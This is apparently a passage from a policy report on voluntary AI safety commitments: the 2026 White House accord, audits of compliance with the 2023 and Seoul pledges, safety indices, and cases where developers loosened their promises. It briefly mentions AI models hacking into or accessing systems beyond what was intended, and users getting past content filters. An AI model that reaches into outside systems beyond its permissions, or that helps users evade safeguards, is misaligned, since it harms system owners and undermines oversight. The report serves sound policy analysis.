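Trump published the accord on Truth Social, his social media site, the day he signed it. The chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) also signed it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, which he founded and which is now part of SpaceX.

The press uses two names for the document. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The document is two pages long, and one of those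 pages contains only signatures.

The accord's wording is softer than some coverage suggests. Webindia123 writes that the document "mandates" four layers of controls and audits, but Mascellino reports that companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish them. The signatories add that their own six companies "are committed to doing this", so the text is a promise by those companies and a recommendation to every other developer.

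### The four layers

**Internal controls.** Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, during training and deployment. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This clause followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It is unusually concrete because if a model breaks into an outsider's computer, that person can tell that something went wrong.

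The rest of the accord is much less definite. It sets no level of capability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards, and it specifies no tests. A company must fix the problems it finds, but it decides what counts as a problem and whether to keep a model in use in the meantime. The Seoul commitments of 2024 at least required companies to set thresholds beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model.

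**An internal checking team.** Each company also promises to empower a team to make sure that the controls work as intended and that faults are repaired. Many banks similarly have some employees manage risks and others check how well they do it. This separation helps because people who built a monitoring system may not notice, or may not want to report, that it has failed.

The company appoints the team. The accord doesn't specify whether team members may also work on the controls they check, or whether they can stop a release. Both a team of two that reports to the head of product development and a large department with its own budget and a veto would meet the description.

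An independent **external auditor or evaluator** must assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The company chooses this outsider too, and auditors' independence from the companies that pay them is a problem in every industry. The accord leaves open how often the outsider must repeat the assessment, what qualifications it needs and whether it can see unreleased models or internal records.

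Under the accord, a company can hire an "auditor or evaluator," but the two do different jobs. An auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard, while an evaluator usually tests the model itself. Suppose a company designs a filter to block 90 percent of requests for help with a chemical weapon. An auditor who finds that it blocks 90 percent can report that it works as intended. An evaluator might discover that the answers to the other 10 percent are enough to guide a determined user through the whole process.

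An independent committee of the company's board must oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems. This may be the most useful of the four promises, because directors who have received a written warning can't easily claim later that nobody told them, and an engineer whose manager has dismissed their concerns might find the committee more receptive.

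The accord doesn't define "independent". A director might have no job at the company and still owe the seat to its founder. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. Since xAI belongs to SpaceX, its committee will presumably consist of SpaceX directors, who also oversee the rocket business.

The accord entitles only the committee to receive the reports. The government, the public and the other signatories have no right to see them. An auditor could find a serious fault, the company could take a year to repair it, and its customers might never know.

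Several layers of checks can catch far more failures than one layer can. Suppose the controls, the internal team and the external auditor would each miss one serious failure in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one failure in 125. But the internal team and the auditor only have to establish whether the controls work as the company intended. If the company's intentions are too modest, for example because it never thought to monitor a certain kind of behaviour, all three may miss the same failure every time.

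### What happens after a breach

The accord sets no penalties, names no enforcer and does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump compared the document to "a constitution", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, though a constitution, unlike the accord, is enforced by courts.

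Trump argued that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That complexity is a reason to give inspectors technical training and good access, but it doesn't explain why a company should face no consequences for failing to hire an auditor, since anyone could understand that failure. Trump also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive claim.

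In the earlier example of two competing developers, each kept its safeguards only if the expected penalty for skipping them was large enough. Auditors can make detection much more likely, but the accord imposes no fines, so the expected fine remains zero. The accord can therefore deter a developer only through other harms to the company, such as lost customers or a damaged reputation, and these depend on someone outside the company learning of the violation.

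The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that they would take the steps in any case. This is a weak legal backstop, because Trump promised never to "stifle" AI on the day he signed, and Duball reports that he still opposes federal legislation. In 2023, by contrast, the companies made their promises to an administration that was preparing laws on the same subject.

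The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The accord doesn't require them to exchange any audit results. If they compared results at these meetings, they might put pressure on one another, as the heads of nuclear companies did when they heard one another's grades.

### The deadlines of December 2026

The accord set no timetable. At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to the Associated Press, and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. By December the administration had a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, and they agreed on a timetable.

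By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for its board committee to meet and review compliance with the accord is the least firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" hold that meeting by 31 January 2027.

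The dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap, but they may not be able to tell whether it has hired a competent auditor, because companies do not have to publish the contract. Stan (2026) pointed out on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

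The order of the deadlines also limits what the early reviews can achieve. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may have little to audit at first, although they could help by criticising the drafts. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so a committee that meets on time can confirm that its company has written standards but can hardly know how well they work.

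### Compared with the 2023 commitments

Five of the six companies, all but xAI, had already made the 2023 White House commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026, so the accord covers fewer developers as well as fewer subjects.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming before release | Monitoring during training and deployment, with no set test before release |
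| Role of outsiders | Look for weaknesses in models | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| Responsibility within the company | Left to the company | A checking team and a board committee |
| Public reporting | A report on each significant new model | None required |
| Exchange between companies | Information about dangers and attempts to get around safeguards | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
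| Model weights | Protection against theft | No specific promise |
| Wider public concerns | Marking AI-generated content, research on bias and privacy | No specific promise |
| Relation to law | Last until regulation on the same issues takes effect | Law "may make sense" over time |

The accord is more specific about who does what inside a company. In 2023, a company could hire outside testers, receive an alarming report and leave it with the product team. Under the accord, a committee of directors must see the auditors' reports and make sure somebody acts on them. The accord also applies during a model's training and after its release, which matters because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

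The accord is weaker than the companies' 2023 promises on what the public learns and when outsiders get involved. It doesn't require a company to bring in outsiders before releasing a model, so an auditor could arrive months after millions of people had started using it. It also drops the promise of public reports. The companies have not withdrawn their 2023 promises, but leaving a duty out of the new agreement makes that duty easier to neglect.

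In 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported that some of that year's commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord still lets each company choose its own auditor and does not make anyone outside the company responsible for acting on the results.

How much the accord will constrain the signatories depends on what they would have done without it. According to the Associated Press, they already take some of the steps in some form or had already promised to take them. Anthropic's board, for instance, already received risk reports, and an OpenAI board committee oversaw safety decisions. For such companies, the main new constraint may be regular external audits, if these turn out to be thorough.

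### The arguments over the accord

The administration presents the accord as an alternative to regulation. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump describes AI as a race with China that has no second place, and on that view any rule that slows American companies looks dangerous.

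Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord more carefully. He told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, which companies need to improve safety as well as capabilities. A law that required a particular kind of monitoring could keep companies using it after researchers had found something better. But a law could avoid this by requiring competent external audits and leaving the choice of methods open, much as the accord does.

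In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves other questions unanswered. Such a standard could be valuable even without a penalty, because customers and insurers could ask any developer whether it had the four layers, and legislators could later turn them into law with some experience of how they worked.

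The best argument for the accord is probably that no federal law was about to take its place. Congress was deadlocked, and opponents in the Senate blocked an AI bill on the day of the signing. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. The accord is weaker than a well-designed statute would be, but its promise to hire auditors is better than nothing. Some signatories made only modest claims for it. Zuckerberg said "this is a start", and Amodei said that how to address AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion.

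Shortly before the signing, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued against relying on such promises. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he calls for ensuring that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. The accord does little to ensure this. Company employees run the controls and check them, the auditor works for the company, and the directors are generally accountable to shareholders. All of them could do their jobs honestly and still accept a risk that the people exposed to it would have refused.

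Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, raised a similar point about the companies' intentions and warned that hacking incidents would have greater consequences as models improved. If Jia is right, checks that are adequate for 2026 models may not be adequate a year later, and the accord has no deadline for review.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm from AI was through legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. That goes too far, since a company can prevent some accidents by finding a fault in time, and the accord may help it do so. But the accord leaves the race Pascal describes unchanged, and a developer whose auditor recommends three more months of work still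 has to decide whether to let a rival release first.

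## How far companies have kept their public promises

The 2023 White House commitments included no monitoring, so researchers have tried to check from outside whether companies kept them, mostly by reading what the companies publish. The most detailed attempt covers all 16 signatories and all eight promises.

### Turning a promise into a score

A promise to protect model weights is too broad to mark simply as kept or broken. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each based on words from the text the companies signed. Each promise had between two and seven indicators. They judged 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 judgements.

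For each company, the researchers collected blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and policies, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. They counted only what the company had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, giving a 1 if they found sufficient public evidence and a 0 otherwise. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators on which it received a 1.

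One indicator covers the companies' promise of "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to notice an employee who is trying to steal or leak a model. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic a 1 because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme. They gave Amazon a 0 because they found no public evidence of a programme covering Nova, its flagship model, though Amazon may well have one. Anthropic's score rests on a policy document, which can't show whether the programme is robust.

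### The White House commitments

OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent. Anthropic followed with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues report an average of 53.3 percent in the results of their published paper and 54 percent in its abstract, and other versions differ by a point or so.

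Outside testing was the part of the first promise that was most clearly new for the original signatories. Wang and colleagues found sufficient evidence of it at eight of the 16 companies, including four of the first seven to sign: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The other three, Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft, did not score a point for it. Amazon's score is doubtful, because the researchers recorded no relevant evidence of external red-teaming under this indicator but noted under another that Amazon reported using it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the promise.

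Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The published paper also contains a higher average, 22.9 percent, which is correct only if Palantir scores 100 percent, as it does in a chart in the longer version. The 17 percent average matches the published list, where Palantir scores zero. Some signatories largely don't develop their own models, so a zero may mean only that they had little to protect.

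Companies scored highest, with an average of 92 percent, on the promise to mark AI-generated sound and images. This average is misleading because companies that make no such content received full marks. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that did make audio or visual models averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other promise.

All 16 companies received a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements giving the institute access to their models.

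The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, though the first had slightly longer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the promises fitted its existing business practices better. This is plausible, since those seven companies had negotiated the text.

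Members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten signatories. The six members are the original seven signatories without Inflection, which scored 37 percent. Comparing members with non-members is therefore nearly the same as comparing early with late signatories, so the data can't show whether joining the Forum made a difference. Membership also earned points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence on two indicators about sharing information, but those indicators can explain at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members. Much of the rest may be because the members build the kind of models the promises were written for.

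Wang and colleagues see the lack of any way to monitor the promises as their main design flaw. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to show the public anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on them. The 2026 White House accord would be even harder to score this way because it requires no public reports.

The researchers also criticise the commitments' vague wording, which caused much of the initial disagreement between the two scorers. The scorers had to decide, for instance, what counts as protecting children. The researchers recommend that future commitments include a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also recommend different commitments for different kinds of business, so that a company without models doesn't have to promise to guard them.

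### What the companies reply

Eight signatories had publicly discussed how they were keeping the White House promises, but Wang and colleagues didn't always accept their claims. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted this as public reporting, but gave points for sharing information only if a company shared something that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who report security flaws, but didn't specify that it covered its AI systems.

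Anthropic published a page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to other developers but note that it shows only Anthropic's view of its own record.

A year after the first seven companies signed, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked them about their progress for *MIT Technology Review*. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence of work on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, public reporting and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. The companies' own answers show much the same strengths and weaknesses as the later scores.

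### The Seoul commitments

The promise made at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is one of the easy ones to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published frameworks from ten of the original 16 signatories, although xAI's was still a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none. Of the four companies that signed later, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, and 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

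In February 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, used a stricter count and concluded that most of the 16 companies had not fully met the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Among those that fell short, it named Meta, which had published a framework, and Mistral, which had not. This result is compatible with the more favorable count, because a company can publish a framework that leaves out something it promised to include.

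Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute also asked companies how far they had put their frameworks into practice. Anthropic answered that most of its policies, processes and safeguards were fully in operation. The index gives Meta the same status and describes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still putting their frameworks into practice. This information comes mostly from the companies themselves.

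### How much the frameworks promise

A company can meet the Seoul deadline with a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, rated 12 frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers quoted the relevant text, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement.

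Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. These figures partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues therefore calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion. Such a company would score 51 percent, almost three times the median, by adopting only practices that at least one developer had already written into its framework.

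| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% |

Governance has the widest gap, and companies have the least excuse for it because they can copy arrangements from other industries. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. They have more excuse in risk analysis, where even the best practices combined score only 28 percent and some of the methods may not exist yet. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether its thresholds are strict enough.

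These ratings assess what companies promised, not what they did, so a company that ignored an ambitious framework would score higher than one that kept modest promises. They also apply to older versions of the frameworks. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all revised their frameworks.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, relies on expert judgement instead of a checklist. For the July 2026 edition of its index, staff gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute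 averaged their grades.

Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, with a score of 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, and Meta (1.32) a D+. The index's text gives OpenAI a C+, but the company's score is just below the 2.3 required for that grade. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Some of the indicators concern promises, such as whether companies have submitted reports under the G7's code of conduct. Of the six companies based in G7 countries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. Reviewers also criticised the four highest-ranked companies for weakening earlier commitments to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode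 before governments had built a lasting alternative.

Other indicators have little to do with promises. The experts considered military work, results on safety benchmarks and whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could therefore receive a poor grade without breaking any promises.

Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Five had also taken part in the previous edition, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called a win for transparency. A survey can reveal facts that a search of published documents would miss. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that a model had been in broad use inside the company before outsiders finished testing it. This is compatible with the 2023 promise, which concerned tests before public release.

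xAI didn't answer the survey, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Its silence is unlikely to be the only reason. Reviewers failed it on current harms, citing reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only how much developers tell the public. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. Seven companies wrote reports about their own models, and the researchers prepared reports on the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

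IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, the highest score since the index began. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14. The average was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025. They also scored a different set of companies. Because of these changes, the lower average doesn't by itself show that companies became more secretive, but some clearly did. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used to train its model, and in 2025 it disclosed neither.

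The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, publishing rankings may bring the worst performers up to the average without encouraging any company to go further.

### Where the rankings agree and differ

The table compares eight companies across these measures.

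| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | Transparency Index, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 | Framework promised at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Middle group | C | Published |
| Anthropic | 80% | Middle group | C+ | Published |
| Google | 77% | Middle group | C | Published |
| Amazon | 67% | Middle group | Not graded | Published |
| Meta | 67% | Middle group | D+ | Published |
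| IBM | 53% | Top group | Not graded | Summary of existing practices |
| xAI | Did not sign | Bottom group | F | Published |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Bottom group | F | Not published |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead on both the White House promises and the Safety Index, while xAI and Mistral do badly on both of the newer indices. The measures draw on many of the same documents and sometimes on the same people's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Klyman and Bommasani helped to produce both the White House scores and the Transparency Index. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks, though its own experts did the grading.

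Small differences in rank mean very little. OpenAI beat Anthropic on the White House promises by one indicator, but the two scorers had initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company.

IBM's results vary most between assessments. It leads on transparency, but it came seventh on the White House promises and had only summarised its existing practices when METR checked for a Seoul framework. The Transparency Index gives credit for details about training data, energy and computing power, which none of the White House promises requires. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose much more than others, perhaps because their customers ask for it. The White House promises do cover red-teaming and the protection of model weights, and IBM scored zero on both.

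Two assessments can score the same practice differently. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic a point for running an invitation-only programme that paid people to find safety flaws in its models. The Transparency Index awards a point for a public programme of this kind, and Anthropic didn't receive it, probably because outsiders couldn't join without an invitation.

The average score also depends on how the promises are weighted. Wang and colleagues count every indicator equally, so the promise of public reports, with seven indicators, affects a company's score more than three times as much as the promise to reward people who find flaws, which has two. If each promise counted equally, the average score would fall from 53 to 49 percent. Neither method accounts for how much harm a broken promise might do, though a stolen model could be far more dangerous than a missing page on a model's limitations.

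### Silence and publication

On an indicator that requires public evidence of testing, a developer that tests a model for six weeks but publishes nothing would score 0, while one that tests for a day and publishes a short report would score 1.

Companies can have good reason not to disclose exactly how they protect their model weights, because the details would help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but still scored silence as zero. They point out that at least one company had met each of their indicators on the subject, so others could probably disclose more without putting their models at risk. The Future of Life Institute instead left out companies' spending on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. A company that kept this information secret could therefore lose points on Wang and colleagues' measure but not on the Institute's.

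A lack of public documents also means different things in different countries. Chinese developers work under rules that rely less on such documents than American and European practice does. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules so that they wouldn't automatically assume a company lacked a safeguard because it hadn't published a document about it.

Scoring companies on what they publish can also give them more credit than their conduct deserves. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. As a rule, they credited helpful steps even if a company's other behaviour contradicted them. The Future of Life Institute assumes that companies' official reports are true, and calls this a significant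 limitation given the stakes.

The real rate of compliance could be higher or lower than the 53 percent Wang and colleagues found. A company can raise its score by publishing more about what it already does, which would help outsiders judge it but wouldn't make its models safer.

### What companies would have done anyway

None of these measures shows what a company would have done without making the promise. Wang and colleagues searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so some practices that earned points may be older than the promises. Adobe, for example, received a point for forming the Content Authenticity Initiative, which it had announced in 2019, four years before it signed. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company has to tell customers this to sell a model, and Wang and colleagues attribute the reporting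 to market forces.

A better test would apply the same indicators to companies that didn't sign, before and after July 2023. Researchers could make this comparison for Responsible Care, but it would be much harder for AI. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek didn't sign the White House commitments, but all three started in 2023 and have almost no record from before that July.

The Seoul commitments offer somewhat better evidence of an effect. Only three of the 16 original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had published a safety framework before the summit, and seven more did so afterwards. The 2026 Safety Index covered nine companies. Five of the seven that had signed at Seoul had a published framework, while the two that hadn't signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had none. By then, laws in California and Europe had also begun to require such documents, and the companies that signed may have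 been more willing to write one anyway. Still, the commitments called for a specific document by a specific date, and they probably led some of the seven companies that published after the summit to write a framework they would otherwise have written later or not at all. However, writing a framework demands far less of a developer than delaying a model because of it.

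## What developers did when a promise became costly

Most of the promises that researchers have scored are promises to publish something. A company can usually do that without losing a customer, so keeping such a promise shows little about whether promises constrain developers. The best available evidence comes from the few public cases in which a developer had a model ready to sell, a rival close behind and a promise that would delay or prevent the model's release.

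### Missed deadlines and abandoned pledges

Google had promised the White House a report on each significant new model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a short model card, its version of a system card, until 16 April. To publish the card with the model, Google would have had to finish it sooner or delay the release by three weeks. Google said that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. The promise set no deadline, so Google could argue that it had kept its word. But people were already using the model without knowing what the tests had found, and in August 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

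xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline, and said it would finish a revised version within three months. The revised version appeared on 20 August, more than three months late. In July, while the framework was still a draft, xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model so far. Writing a framework is cheap, but a finished one might have committed the company to particular tests of Grok 4. xAI does not appear to have explained the delay.

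In July 2023 OpenAI made a much more expensive promise, pledging a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The same chips could have trained and run products. By May 2024 both leaders of the research team had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Former employees told the magazine Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, and that the team never came close to receiving a fifth.

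Even so, OpenAI hadn't clearly broken the pledge, because it had until 2027 to keep it. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing power in 2023. It owed the research 20 of them, but could provide 1 in the first year and 19 later. If its total supply grew tenfold in the meantime, those 19 units would be less than 2 percent of it. OpenAI said it would continue the work in its other research groups, which makes it very hard for outsiders to tell how much computing power the work receives.

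Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons may have cost it business at first. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the pledge may not have been the deciding factor. When Google deleted the pledge in February 2025, two senior executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Five months later, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google and three other AI developers. The contracts weren't necessarily for weapons, but they show how much military business was becoming available to AI companies.

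### Rewritten promises

A company can also change a promise that becomes too hard to keep. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower on OpenAI's own scale. The April 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI presented the new text as clearer and more focused. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the framework's new clause on rivals with weaker safeguards.

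Anthropic's changes are easier to follow because its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a change log. The table shows four of the changes that loosened a requirement.

| Date | Earlier rule | Later rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards | Capabilities don't come "grouped in discrete levels" |
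| May 2025 | Security standard excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the risk |
| February 2026 | "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | For its industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | If careful developers paused alone, careless ones would set the pace |
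| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance can read the full risk report | At least 200 employees can read it | The company is growing and some details are highly sensitive |

The timing of the May 2025 change looks bad. Anthropic lowered the security standard just as it had to meet it, in the same month that it first put its AI Safety Level 3 protections into effect. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from someone bypassing the safeguards than from theft. That is reasonable, but a single employee who stole a model and published it could also give large numbers of people an unguarded copy.

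Yet the same policy probably made Anthropic do more than it otherwise would have. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous content to comply with the Level 3 standard. It applied the standard as a precaution, before it could establish that its models had crossed the threshold. This is the company's own account, and it described the costs as reasonable, so the episode shows that Anthropic accepted moderate costs to comply with the policy, but not whether it would have accepted large ones.

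Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause training before it ever had to do so. Its safety levels originally required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to wording quoted by PC Gamer. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It then replaced the policy two weeks later.

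Besides competition, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. It cited research by the think tank RAND that found security against the most capable governments' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Openly dropping the promise was more honest than that would have been, but Anthropic still dropped it when keeping it was about to become expensive.

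Later revisions strengthened some of Anthropic's commitments and loosened others. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the automated research threshold, so that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it equally. Four months later Anthropic announced that it had met the narrower threshold, which suggests that it had not made the change to avoid its own rule.

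### The restriction of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its most capable model, although no specific promise required it to. On 7 April it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare because the model was so good at finding security flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, so the policy didn't require the company to restrict a model for its hacking ability.

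Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Claude Mythos Preview but announced no plans to release the model commercially. It had never before published a model card without also selling the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But nine weeks later, on 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

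Anthropic lost nine weeks of general sales to the restriction, but it also gained a great deal of attention. InfoQ (2026) reported that Reddit users asked whether the warnings were marketing, and recalled that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 over safety concerns. The research group Epoch AI later examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The danger was probably real, although the publicity may have made the restriction easier to afford.

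### Agents that reached outside systems

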